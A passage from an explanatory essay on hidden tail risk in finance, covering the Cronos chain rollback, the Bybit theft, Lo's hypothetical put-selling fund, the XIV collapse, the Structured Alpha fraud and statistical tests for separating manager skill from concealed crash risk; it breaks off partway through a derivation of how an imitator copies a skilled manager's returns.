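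On Cronos, a blockchain linked to the exchange Crypto.com, the validators reversed the history themselves. On 30 August 2026 an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from a lending service. The validators stopped the chain and agreed to restart it from the last block before the attack. This discarded 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour and 54 minutes of history, and reversed about $111.2 million (The Block, *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback*, 2026). Another $9.19 million had already moved to other chains. The restart also erased every unrelated payment from that period, so a supplier who had shipped goods against one of them would have lost the money.

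Cronos blocks normally become final as soon as the validators have voted for them, but the validators can still reverse them if they agree to. White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, notes that Cronos has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum are safe from such reversals mainly because nobody could coordinate thousands of independent participants. That is probably right today, but it depends on the network's size. In August 2010, when Bitcoin was tiny, its users replaced 53 blocks to remove coins that a bug had created.

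### The Bybit theft

A transfer can also pass all these checks and still be a theft. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. Its staff were making a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet through a website run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code so that it behaved differently for Bybit. The signers saw the transfer they expected, with the correct address, but their signing devices received an instruction that replaced the program controlling the wallet with one written by the thieves. Once enough people had signed, the thieves emptied the wallet.

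The signatures were genuine, and Ethereum's validators processed the transactions correctly. Within about 15 minutes, the theft was as final as any other payment. Waiting for more confirmations would only have made it more certain that the transfer was permanent.

Citibank's staff also mistook the payment they approved for a different one, but Citibank knew the recipients, so it could ask for the money back and sue those who refused. Bybit couldn't do this because its funds went to anonymous addresses, so its only good chance to catch the problem was before signing. Someone could have done the ordinary reconciliation then, instead of the morning after, by decoding the instruction on a separate computer, without using Safe's website, and comparing it with the intended transfer.

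### Why this risk can be calculated

A supplier who waits for confirmations needs to estimate only the attacker's share, because everything else in the formula follows from published rules. The next block comes from either the honest miners or the attacker, and a successful attack can take back the payment but can't create a further debt. Unlike someone watching throws of Taleb and Pilpel's die, the supplier can learn from Bitcoin's rules every way the race can end before it starts.

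The attacker's share is still a guess, as Ethereum Classic's users learned, but the supplier can guess high. Assuming 30 percent instead of 10 means waiting about four hours instead of one. The formula doesn't include the probability of a software bug, an agreement among validators or a false display on a signer's screen. The supplier can at least list these risks in advance and take a separate precaution against each, such as keeping software up to date, avoiding chains that a few companies control and decoding an instruction before signing it.

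## How can a strategy gain steadily for years while carrying a ruinous loss?

A supplier waiting for a bitcoin payment can lose only that payment. Someone who sells a put option is paid immediately but may later owe an amount that depends on how far the market falls.

The economist James Hamilton gives a real price on his blog, Econbrowser. With the S&P 500 at about 1,250, a put with a strike of 1,150, expiring in March 2006, cost about $750. It would pay the buyer $100 for every point the index finished below the strike. The seller receives the $750 on the first day and posts margin. If the index falls by less than 8 percent, the put expires worthless, and the seller keeps the $750, gets the margin back and can sell another put. If the index falls by 20 percent, to 1,000, the seller owes $15,000, twenty times the premium.

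Suppose such a fall happens in one period out of 20, and the index stays above the strike in the other 19. On average, the seller collects $750 twenty times and pays out $15,000 once, and so breaks even. But the seller has a 60 percent chance of getting through the first ten sales without paying anything, which would leave a record with no losses.

### What leverage adds

This put could cost its seller at most $115,000, if the index fell to zero. A cautious seller who sets aside the whole amount earns 0.65 percent from the premium, plus interest on the cash. A 20 percent fall in the index would cost this seller $14,250 after counting the premium, or about 12 percent of the money set aside. The seller could survive that unpleasant loss, but a 0.65 percent return is too low to attract investors.

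A bolder seller with the same $115,000 sells nine puts and earns $6,750, or 5.9 percent. After a 20 percent fall, this seller owes $135,000, which wipes out the capital and the premiums and leaves a debt of $13,250. Selling nine times as many puts multiplied both the gain and the loss by nine, but in most periods only the gain shows up.

Exchanges allow positions like this because the margin they require is much smaller than the largest possible payout. For the hypothetical fund's first trade, Lo calculates a margin requirement of about $6.1 million. The fund had $10 million of capital, and the puts it had sold could in theory have cost it $82.8 million.

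### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo called this fund Capital Decimation Partners. He produced its track record by applying one rule to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. On each monthly expiration day, the fund sells S&P 500 puts that expire within three months and have strikes about 7 percent below the index. Margin requirements limit how many it can sell, and Lo lets it use about 60 percent of its capital to meet them. The fund keeps its profits, so its positions can grow.

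| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Best month | 27.0% | 14.0% |

Lo's totals include the original stake, so an investor who put in $1 million at the start would have had about $27 million at the end. The fund made money in every calendar year and beat the index in all but 1995. In 1994, when the index lost 1.6 percent, the fund gained 33.6 percent. Following the rule requires no opinion about any company, though most investors would take these returns as evidence of great skill.

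The fund even survived a crisis. In August and September 1998, around the time of Russia's default, the index fell by 14 percent and the fund lost 31.5 percent. The fund then more than recovered the loss by gaining 27.0 percent in October and 22.8 percent in November. A crisis raises the price of puts, so a seller who survives one can collect larger premiums afterwards. Anyone reviewing the fund at the end of that year would have seen a gain of 87.3 percent and might reasonably have concluded that the strategy had passed a severe test.

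The ruinous loss hadn't occurred because the period contained no sudden crash. In its worst month the index fell 8.9 percent, whereas on 19 October 1987, about four years before the record begins, it fell about 20 percent in a single day. The fund would have lost all its capital on its first trade if the index had finished 19.4 percent lower at expiry, and margin calls would probably have forced it to close the position before then. The record also stops just before the long fall in share prices that began in 2000.

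The fund's small losses were a poor guide to its large ones, even when the index fell by a similar amount. The fund lost 0.1 percent in April 1994, 16.2 percent in September 1998 and 3.1 percent in August 1999, though the index fell by between 5 and 6 percent in each of those months. The size of the loss depended on how close the index already was to the puts' strike prices and on how much the puts rose in price.

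Calm years also make a strategy like this look safer than shares. Over the eight years the fund's standard deviation was higher than the index's, but in 1993 it was only about 0.9 percent a month, against 1.5 percent for the index. Many institutions use risk budgeting, which means they set the size of each investment by its measured risk. Lo warns that this can lead to unusually large allocations to such funds. Based on the 1993 figures, an institution that wanted equal risk from the two would have put about 1.7 times as much money into the fund as into the index. A manager whose limit was a standard deviation of 3 percent a month could have tripled the position. In August 1998 the fund lost about 20 times its 1993 standard deviation.

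Lo's published table also overstates the fund's profit for 1992 by $755,406, as a reader of Econbrowser with audit training found by adding up the trades. The table counts $1,868,750 of profit on the first 2,300 puts, although the fund had sold them for only $1,063,750. Correcting the mistakes reduces the return for 1992 from 46.9 percent to about 39 percent, which makes no difference to Lo's argument. Adding up the trades was enough to find the error, but it could not have revealed the chance of a crash.

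### Signs of the same pattern in real hedge funds

Lo also looked for uneven responses to the market in indexes of real hedge funds, using monthly returns from January 1996 to November 1999. The usual measure of a fund's response is its beta, the percentage the fund typically moves when the market moves 1 percent. Lo estimated one beta for months when the S&P 500 rose and another for months when it fell. A put seller should have a low beta in rising markets, since the premium is fixed, and a high one in falling markets.

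The index of hedge funds that bought shares in emerging markets fits this description. Its beta was 0.16 when the S&P 500 rose and 1.49 when it fell, so a 10 percent rise went with a gain of about 1.6 percent and a 10 percent fall with a loss of about 15 percent. Funds that traded differences between option prices had a beta of −0.78 when the S&P 500 rose and 0.33 when it fell, so they tended to do worse after a large move in either direction. A fund that sold both puts and calls (options that pay when a price rises) would behave this way.

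These figures don't prove that the managers were selling options. Four years is a short period, and the 1998 crisis, which hit emerging markets especially hard, probably influenced the result strongly. But a fund could expose an investor to the same losses without ever selling a put. Someone who saw only the beta of 0.16 would have thought that the emerging-market funds hardly depended on American shares.

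### When selling insurance makes sense

Selling puts can be sensible and honest, since the seller is providing insurance to the buyer. A crash hits most investments at once, so the seller can't remove the risk by diversifying. In a reply to a reader on Econbrowser, Hamilton argues that investors who dislike risk should demand a higher average return for bearing one they can't diversify away. Part of the profit from selling puts may therefore be fair compensation for bearing the risk of a crash.

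Whether the pay is fair depends on how often the crash comes. If the 20 percent fall in the earlier example happens in 3 percent of periods, the average payout is $450 and the seller makes an average of $300 per sale. If it happens in 8 percent of periods, the average payout is $1,200 and the seller loses an average of $450 per sale. The chance of ten sales in a row without a payout is 74 percent in the first case and 43 percent in the second, so an investor who sees a clean record of that length has little basis for deciding which of the two businesses produced it.

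Reinsurers, which insure other insurers against disasters such as hurricanes, sell this kind of protection openly. Lo points out that they know how large the losses from each type of catastrophe can be and set their reserves accordingly. An option seller can likewise hold enough cash to pay after a crash, or spend part of the premium on a second put with a lower strike. A seller of the 1,150 put who also buys one with a strike of 1,000 can never owe more than $15,000, even if the index halves.

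It is wrong to hide the risk from the people who bear it or to charge too little for bearing it. But disclosing the risk and charging a fair price don't protect a seller who has taken on too much of it. The 20 percent fall ruins the seller with nine puts and $115,000 even if the investors knew about the puts and $750 was a fair premium.

### XIV

XIV was an exchange-traded note, a debt of the bank Credit Suisse that people could buy and sell on the stock exchange like a share. Its value depended on the VIX, an index calculated from option prices that measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month. Traders can bet on the VIX through futures, which are agreements to trade at a set price on a later date. Each day, XIV moved by the opposite percentage to an index of these futures, so its holders gained while markets were calm and lost when markets became turbulent,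 much like somebody who sells puts. XIV's investors had a written warning of the risk.

The Second Circuit's appeal decision in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021) gives the most detailed account. It takes its facts from the investors' complaint, as courts do at that stage of a case. The note mostly rose from 2010 until early 2018, with sharp drops in 2011, 2015 and 2016. By the end of that period, investors held about $1.9 billion of it.

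Its weakness was a trade the issuer had to make at the end of each day. Suppose a product has $100 of investors' money and has bet $100 against the futures. If the futures rise by 30 percent, the product loses $30 and has $70 left, but its bet has grown to $130. To cut the bet to $70, the issuer has to buy $60 of futures. Other products offered twice the daily gain on VIX futures, so one with $100 of investors' money holds $200 of futures. After the same rise, it has $160 of money and $260 of futures. It needs $320 of futures, so its issuer also has to buy $60. When the VIX jumped, issuers of both kinds of product had to buy the same futures at the same time.

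On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by about 4 percent, and XIV dropped from $108.37 to $72.59 by the 4 pm close. In the next 15 minutes, according to the complaint, Credit Suisse bought more than 105,000 VIX futures, about a quarter of the market. The price of the futures rose, which reduced the value of the note and forced more buying. XIV was worth about $20 at 4:09 and just over $4 at 4:15, more than 96 percent below the previous day's closing value. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, puts the fall at 84 percent. Either figure exceeded the 80 percent one-day loss that allowed Credit Suisse to end the note. It paid holders $5.99 per note, and they lost about $1.8 billion in market value.

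Even XIV's published value was wrong from 4:09 to 5:09. It stayed between about $24 and $27 while the note was worth less than $5. Investors who thought XIV had survived bought more than $700 million of the note.

Past data would not have prepared anyone for this. The complaint estimates that a 4 percent fall in shares should have raised the futures by 15 to 25 percent, but they nearly doubled. The prospectus did describe the note as a short-term trading vehicle and warn that "[t]he long term expected value of your ETNs is zero". Many people still used such products for long-term bets on calm markets, which BIS compares to "collecting pennies in front of a steamroller". But to foresee the loss, even an investor who understood every term of the note would have needed to know how many futures the issuers would have to buy at once and how few people would be willing to sell.

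Whether Credit Suisse acted in good faith is still in dispute. The investors allege that the bank learned from the three earlier drops that its own buying could make the note's price collapse, sold millions more notes anyway, and then profited from the collapse. The Second Circuit held in 2021 that this would be market manipulation if proved, and let the claim go ahead. A judge allowed it to proceed as a class action in February 2025, according to Cohen Milstein's *Set Capital, et al. v. Credit Suisse Group AG, et al*, a page from the investors' lawyers. The case was still active in March 2026, the date of Cohen Milstein's *Consol. Third Amended Complaint* (2026). But bad faith isn't needed to explain the collapse. CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* summarises a study by Patrick Augustin, Ing-Haw Cheng and Ludovic Van den Bergen, who attribute it to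 forced buying in a market where a few products held a large share of the contracts.

The same jump in volatility hit the option-selling firm LJM, whose funds lost more than $1 billion that month, according to a complaint by the SEC (2021). LJM had told investors that one of its funds was unlikely to lose more than 20 percent in a day. The SEC alleges that LJM got this number by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9 percent, and rounding up. If that is true, the figure that investors took for an estimate of the hidden loss only restated the fund's track record.

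### Structured Alpha

An American asset-management subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz ran 17 funds under the name Structured Alpha. At their peak they held more than $11 billion, much of it from pension funds for workers such as teachers and bus drivers. Each Structured Alpha fund aimed to match a benchmark, such as the S&P 500, and to earn an extra return by trading options. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* describes what went wrong.

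The managers sold options and promised to protect the funds from a crash by buying puts with strikes 10 to 25 percent below the market. In late 2015 these hedges became more expensive, and the managers began buying cheaper ones with lower strikes, without telling investors. From February 2018 the strikes averaged 30 to 50 percent below the market. A put with a strike 45 percent below the market gains some value in a crash, but at expiry it pays nothing unless the market has fallen by more than 45 percent. The cheaper hedges left more profit in ordinary months, and the firm took 30 percent of any return above the benchmark.

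An internal stress test at Allianz's fund company might have caught this, but the Justice Department's indictment of the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, alleges that he told a colleague to buy just enough of the cheap puts to pass it. Nobody in risk or compliance was responsible for checking whether the strike prices matched what the firm had promised investors.

Some investors did ask for more than past returns. A separate Allianz company, whose employees' pay didn't depend on the funds' results, produced daily risk reports that estimated how much each fund would lose in various crashes. But the reports reached investors through the managers, and Tournant and a colleague, Stephen Bond-Nelson, altered more than 75 of them. In one, according to the SEC (2022), they changed a projected loss of 42.15 percent to 4.15 percent by deleting the 2. In another, they halved a projected loss of 30.82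 percent.

They changed the track record too. On 24 August 2015, when markets were in turmoil, one fund lost 18.26 percent. Tournant changed the loss to 9.26 percent in a spreadsheet and had a product specialist send it to an investor. When a potential investor asked for a list of one fund's positions, he changed 31 of the 576 so that options the fund had sold looked like options it had bought for protection, and that investor put money in.

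Other employees on the team knew that the managers were changing numbers. The managers said they were correcting back-office errors, which was believable because the back office did make errors. In 2017 internal auditors noticed outdated risk figures in the marketing material and recommended a thorough review. They gave the review to product specialists on the same team, whose pay depended on the funds' performance.

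The S&P 500 fell by about a third in February and March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. The funds lost more than $7 billion in value, including more than $3.2 billion of the money investors had originally paid in. Some funds lost more than 90 percent, according to an SEC order quoted by Seward & Kissel (2022). The SEC attributed the losses only partly to the weaker hedges, so the promised hedges would probably have reduced the losses without preventing them. If investors had known the real strike prices, they could at least have decided whether to stay in the funds.

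In May 2022 the Allianz fund company agreed to plead guilty to fraud, as did Bond-Nelson and a third manager, Trevor Taylor. The Paypers' *Allianz to pay more than USD 6 bln in US fraud case* lists a criminal fine of $2.33 billion and $3.24 billion in restitution, among other payments. Tournant, who had earned more than $60 million during the fraud, did not plead guilty until June 2024. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Gregoire P. Tournant* (2025), he admitted making false statements to investors and failing to disclose the true risks. The SEC (2025) reported that he was sentenced to 18 months' home confinement, three years' probation, a $250,000 fine and the forfeiture of about $17.6 million.

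## How long a track record would reveal the hidden loss?

Structured Alpha's managers falsified some of their figures, but accurate figures can mislead an investor just as badly. Suppose a fund has a 2 percent chance each month of losing 60 percent and otherwise gains 1 percent. On average it loses 0.22 percent a month (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60 = −0.22), but about 48 percent of such funds (0.98³⁶) would go three years without a loss.

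Suppose one manager in ten really can earn 1 percent a month safely, and the rest run this strategy. Out of 1,000 managers, all 100 skilled ones have a clean record after three years, and so do about 435 of the other 900. An investor who picks a manager with a clean record therefore has about a 19 percent chance (100 in 535) of getting a skilled one, compared with 10 percent when picking at random.

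A single 60 percent loss would show that the hidden risk exists, but each month without one is very little evidence against it. That evidence is even weaker if the loss is rarer and larger, as with the fund in the first section that has a 1 percent chance each month of losing everything.

| Clean record | Chance of skill if the others have a 2% monthly chance of losing 60% | Chance of skill if the others have a 1% monthly chance of losing everything |
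|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| 3 years | 19% | 14% |
| 5 years | 27% | 17% |
| 10 years | 56% | 27% |
| 20 years | 93% | 55% |

These figures assume that the investor knows there are only two kinds of manager and how common each is, which is more than a real investor would know. An investor who knew only that the possible loss was 60 percent could still calculate that the strategy breaks even when the monthly chance of the loss is 1 in 61. A fund with exactly that chance would have a 5 percent probability of going 15 years without the loss. So it takes about 15 years without the loss to rule out a losing strategy with the usual 95 percent confidence, and an investor who doesn't know the size of the loss can't do the calculation.

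### Estimating the chance of a rare event

It takes much longer to estimate the chance itself. The obvious method is to count the years in which the event happened and divide by the number of years observed, T. If the true yearly chance is p, the standard error of this estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

Lo calculates that if an event has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, an investor would need 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of data to estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point. Even then, the investor could say only that the chance was probably between 3 and 7 percent.

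With ten years of data, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points, which is larger than the chance being estimated. The investor also has a 60 percent chance of never seeing the event in that time. The estimate is then zero, and using zero for p in the formula gives a standard error of zero, which looks like complete certainty. Switching from yearly to daily returns doesn't help much, because the data still cover the same ten years.

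Analysts can get a more precise answer from less data by assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, because they then need only the average and the standard deviation to calculate the chance of any loss. Lo objects that hedge-fund returns are far from normal and have many more extreme losses than the bell curve predicts. The added precision therefore depends on an assumption that is least reliable for the extreme losses that matter here.

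Lo's calculation is part of a criticism of value at risk, a common risk measure that typically gives the loss a portfolio should exceed only 5 percent of the time. The fund in the example loses money in only 2 percent of months, so its monthly value at risk at that level shows no loss, even if the analyst knows the true probabilities.

Real data on option selling present the same difficulty. Earlier researchers found such high average returns from selling puts that they concluded the options were overpriced. *Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2006) compared the historical returns with those that standard option-pricing models generate. Even the large profits from selling out-of-the-money puts, the most puzzling result, were not inconsistent with the models, so the sellers may not have been overpaid.

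### Choosing the best of many funds

Investors usually choose among dozens of funds, and the one with the highest measured Sharpe ratio may only have been lucky. Lo calculates the size of this effect when no manager has any skill. He sets every fund's true ratio at zero and assumes the measured ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of funds | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best |
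|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

The best of 30 worthless funds should therefore show a ratio of about 2, slightly higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners. That best ratio would fall below 1.2 only about once in 40 tries. Since the ranking is pure luck, last year's winner is no more likely than any other fund to win next year.

A longer track record does solve this particular problem, because luck averages out. Lo's figures fit a single year of returns. After nine years, the best of the 30 would have an expected annual ratio of only about 0.7. But hidden tail risk doesn't average out this way, because a fund that hasn't yet had its crash reports the same good returns every year. If 30 managers each ran the strategy with the 2 percent chance of a 60 percent loss, and their losses were independent, there would be a 94 percent chance that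 at least one of them would go ten years without such a loss.

Hedge fund databases make the selection worse because few keep the histories of closed funds. Lo attributes this partly to legal reasons and partly to users, who mostly want to compare funds they can still invest in. Suppose 1,000 managers run the risky strategy and each fund closes after its 60 percent loss. After three years, a database that drops closed funds would list about 483 of them, all with perfect records. A researcher using it would estimate the collapse rate at zero.

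### Funds that fail together

A complete database might seem to solve the problem of the 475 years, since 95 funds observed for five years provide 475 fund-years of data. Unfortunately, this works only if the funds' losses are independent. Lo uses a simple model to show how funds can look independent for years and then fall together. The return of fund i in period t is

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i \Lambda_t + I_t Z_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

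Here αᵢ is the fund's own constant return, Λₜ is the market's movement, βᵢ is the fund's sensitivity to it, and εᵢₜ is the fund's own random fluctuation. The unusual term, IₜZₜ, is a shock that hits every fund equally. Iₜ is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, so the shock is usually absent.

Suppose the funds have no sensitivity to the market, as many hedge funds claim. The correlation between two of them, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for unrelated funds, is then

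$$\text{correlation} = \frac{p}{p + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_Z^2}$$

where σ_ε² is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of each fund's own fluctuations and σ_Z² is the variance of the shock. Lo takes p = 0.001 and a shock with ten times the variance of the funds' own fluctuations. The correlation is 0.001/0.101 = 0.0099, which nobody could distinguish from zero in a few years of data. In a period when the shock occurs, however, it is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91.

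If each period is a month, the shock occurs about once every 83 years. A hundred funds observed for five years provide 6,000 monthly returns, but only 60 months in which the shock could have happened. There is a 94 percent chance that it didn't, and adding more funds wouldn't change that probability.

The model also shows why spreading money among funds may protect an investor less than expected. Suppose each fund's own fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 percent a month. An investor who divides money equally among 20 funds gets a combined standard deviation of only 0.22 percent in normal months. In a month with the shock, it is 3.2 percent, about 14 times as high, because the shock moves all 20 funds together. Lo's real-world example is the summer of 1998, when Russia's default made many previously unrelated investments fall at once.

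### A test that allows for an unseen crash

The usual statistical test of a manager's skill is the t-test, which compares the average excess return with how much the returns vary. It can be badly misleading when the data don't include the worst return. The fund that has gained exactly 1 percent every month shows no variation, so its score is infinite.

The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed a replacement in *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* (2011). A companion paper by Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, derives a version of it from Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability. ("Alpha" is the industry's word for excess return that comes from skill.)

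The test counts only growth beyond the benchmark. Let C be the value of $1 after all the excess returns have compounded, so a manager who matches the benchmark has C = 1. A manager without skill may finish above or below 1, but the expected value of C is at most 1. C can't be negative if investors can't lose more than they put in.

These two facts are enough. If C had more than a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, those outcomes alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, and there are no negative outcomes to bring it back down. In general, for any number k,

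$$P(C \ge k) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

To reject "no skill" at the 5 percent level, meaning that an unskilled manager would pass at most one time in 20, the investor needs C to reach 20. This takes ln 20 / ln 1.1, or about 31 years, at an excess return of 10 percent a year, and about 61 years at 5 percent. Three years of a steady 1 percent a month, measured against cash that earns nothing, give C = 1.43, and an unskilled manager could have up to a 70 percent chance of doing as well.

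The standard has to be as high as twentyfold growth because a lower one would pass too many unskilled managers. Suppose a manager takes a gamble each year that multiplies the fund by 1.1 with probability 1/1.1 and otherwise loses everything. The gamble's expected gain is zero, yet the manager has a 38.6 percent chance of surviving ten years and an almost exactly 1 in 20 chance of multiplying the money by 20. Any test that used only returns and accepted less growth would therefore pass this manager more than 5 percent of the time. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows that ordinary options are enough to construct such gambles.

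Foster and colleagues tried both tests on an imaginary fund designed to cheat. The fund holds the S&P 500 and twice a year sells options that add 2 percent to its return. There is about a 2 percent chance that the buyers will exercise the options, which would bankrupt the fund. The t-test gives this fund a p-value below 0.00001. A p-value is the probability that a manager with no skill would produce a record at least this good, so this manager appears almost certain to have skill. The new test gives a p-value of 0.14, which would not convince a careful investor.

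The regular 2 percent jumps might look suspicious, but the manager can hide them. In another of their examples, the manager adds about 0.33 percent every month, with some random variation to make the returns look natural, and accepts a 0.33 percent chance of bankruptcy each month. The fund lasts 25 years on average. Its record would show an excess return of about 4 percent a year, which would be highly significant under the t-test. The new test gives a p-value of 0.37 after 25 years, which is also the fund's chance of surviving that long.

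### How an excellent manager does on the test

Investors who are this cautious will overlook managers who really are good. Foster and colleagues try the test on Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, from November 1976 to December 2010. They subtract the riskless rate from its monthly returns and then remove the part that came from the stock market's general rise. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.00005. The new test gives 0.013, which still passes at the 5 percent level, but with 34 years of returns.

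Calculating what a leveraged investment in Berkshire would have earned can improve this result. Leverage makes a good strategy compound faster and so reach the threshold sooner, but it doesn't make a worthless strategy good. Averaging over several levels of leverage gives a p-value of about 0.00095. If returns follow the standard textbook distribution and the leverage is well chosen, the test loses fairly little compared with the t-test at such strict significance levels, with at most a 20 to 25 percent chance of missing skill the t-test would have found.

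But leverage makes the test harder to apply to funds with hidden risk. If an investor triples the position in the fund from the first example, the monthly gain becomes 3 percent and the 60 percent loss becomes 180 percent. The test requires that C never be negative, so the calculation has to include the cost of insurance against losses above 100 percent. Traded options give a price for insuring Berkshire shares, but normally nobody quotes one for a private fund. An investor who estimated the price from the fund's calm record would conclude that the insurance was nearly free. The tripled position would then have a 13 percent chance of reaching twentyfold growth after eight and a half years, although the test is supposed to limit that chance to 5 percent.

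Even Berkshire's result is less impressive after accounting for how the company was chosen. Foster and colleagues picked it because it was already famous for its returns. The simplest correction for choosing the best of many is the Bonferroni rule, which multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates. If Berkshire is the best of 500 stocks, its p-value rises from 0.00095 to 0.475, which is not statistically significant. Buffett may still have been skilled, but his returns alone can't prove it to someone who found him by looking for the highest returns. That person could also read about what he bought and why.

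The two papers differ on when the investor may apply the test. *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* uses a stronger result, the martingale maximal inequality, under which C has at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* reaching 20, so an investor can stop as soon as it does. Foster and colleagues warn that this isn't safe if the analyst also corrects for the fund's overall sensitivity to the market, because a manager can change that sensitivity halfway through. In their example, a fund doubles its exposure to American shares from 1926 to mid-1968, then bets against them with the same leverage until 2010. Its sensitivity averages zero over the whole period, so the correction removes nothing. By mid-1968 the fund had grown 226-fold, which seems to give a p-value of 0.0044, though it had only borrowed money to buy the market. The version based on Markov's inequality avoids this problem because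 it uses only the final value.

### Manipulation-proof performance measures

Many investors don't want to wait decades for proof of skill and would rather have a score for ranking funds. The Sharpe ratio is a poor choice because managers can easily raise it, and *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes several ways. A manager can report a loss gradually over several months, or move to riskless assets after a lucky start so that later returns hardly vary. Someone who sells one out-of-the-money option and keeps everything in riskless assets has an infinite Sharpe ratio if the option expires worthless.

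Goetzmann and Spiegel, together with Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, worked out what a score would need in order to resist this. It should give each fund a single number and depend on percentage returns, not on the fund's size. A manager with no special information shouldn't be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, while one with real information should. The score should also be consistent with the standard theory of how markets set prices. The measure that meets these conditions is

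$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

where rₜ is the fund's return in period t, r_{f,t} is the riskless return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The number ρ says how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and is usually between 2 and 4. The result is a yearly rate: a riskless investment that beat the ordinary riskless return by this much would be worth as much to the investor as the fund's record.

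With ρ = 3, the formula raises each month's growth to the power −2, so bad months count heavily. A 1 percent gain adds 0.98 to the sum, while a 60 percent loss adds 6.25. Because each month enters the sum separately, a manager can't improve the expected score by changing strategy after a lucky start.

If the riskless rate is zero, the fund from the first example scores +11.9 percent a year after three years without a crash. If one of the 36 months had brought the 60 percent loss, it would have scored −72 percent. The measure therefore penalizes a crash that has happened, and *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* likewise finds that it penalizes tail risk in the distribution of returns. The formula gives −49 percent when applied to the fund's true probabilities, but an investor can apply it only to the returns so far. After three years, 48 percent of these funds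 will score +11.9 percent, the same as a manager who safely earns 1 percent a month.

The "manipulation-proof" guarantee therefore applies to the expected score, averaged over every record the strategy could produce, including those with a crash. A worthless strategy can still get an excellent score most of the time.

Rácz also describes the doubt ratio, a warning sign that Brown and co-authors derived from the same measure in 2010. It is roughly one plus twice the average excess return divided by the variance, so it is very large when returns are good and suspiciously smooth. A fund whose monthly returns alternate between +4 and −2 percent has a ratio of about 23 if the riskless rate is zero. Brown and co-authors found ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical checks for manipulation also flagged about 80 percent of those 34.

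The fund with 36 identical gains has an infinite doubt ratio, so this check would flag it. It would also flag the honest manager who earns 1 percent safely. A dishonest manager who averages 1 percent a month can bring the ratio below 150 by letting the returns vary by about 1.2 percent, which requires only a small holding of ordinary shares.

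## Can fees and penalties separate skilled managers from imitators?

An investor who can't recognise skill from past returns might try to design a contract that only a skilled manager would want to sign. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy individuals, usually pay their managers "two and twenty". Each year the manager receives a management fee of 2 percent of the fund and a performance fee of 20 percent of any gain above a benchmark. An unskilled manager shouldn't expect to beat the benchmark, so the performance fee ought to attract mainly skilled ones.

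A performance fee gives the manager a share of the gains but not of the losses. If a fund beats its benchmark by $10 million one year and falls short by $10 million the next, the manager has earned a $2 million performance fee and the investors have gained nothing over the benchmark. An imitator, a manager without skill who reproduces a skilled manager's returns by taking hidden tail risk, can collect these fees for years. Foster and Young calculated how much an imitator could earn this way, and then looked for a contract that would prevent it.

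### How to copy a skilled manager's returns

In *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007), a newspaper-style summary of their argument, Foster and Young invent a manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat his benchmark by 10 percent a year. Oz looks for an event that market prices imply has a 10 percent chance of happening within the year, such as a crash in share prices or a severe hurricane in Florida, so an option that pays $1 if the event happens costs 10 cents. He sells 110 million of these options for $11 million and puts $110 million of Treasury bills in escrow to guarantee that he can pay the buyers. He spends the remaining $1 million on computers and staff for show.

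There is a 90 percent chance that the event doesn't happen. In that case, with 4 percent interest on the bills, the fund reports a gain of $15.4 million and Oz collects about $4.3 million in fees. If the event does happen, the option buyers take the $110 million and the investors are left with little more than the interest. Oz has nearly a 60 percent chance of getting through five years without the event. Unlike Lo's Capital Decimation Partners, his fund faces no margin calls, because it sets aside the whole payout from the start.

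The same trade can copy any excess return. Suppose a skilled manager's fund grows by a factor of x relative to the benchmark, so that x = 1.10 means an excess return of 10 percent. To keep interest out of the calculation, let the benchmark be cash that earns nothing. The imitator starts the year with w dollars and sells q options at a price of v dollars each. The fund now holds w + vq dollars, and it needs q dollars to pay every buyer if the event happens. The largest number of options it can cover is therefore

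$$q = w + vq, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{w}{1-v}$$

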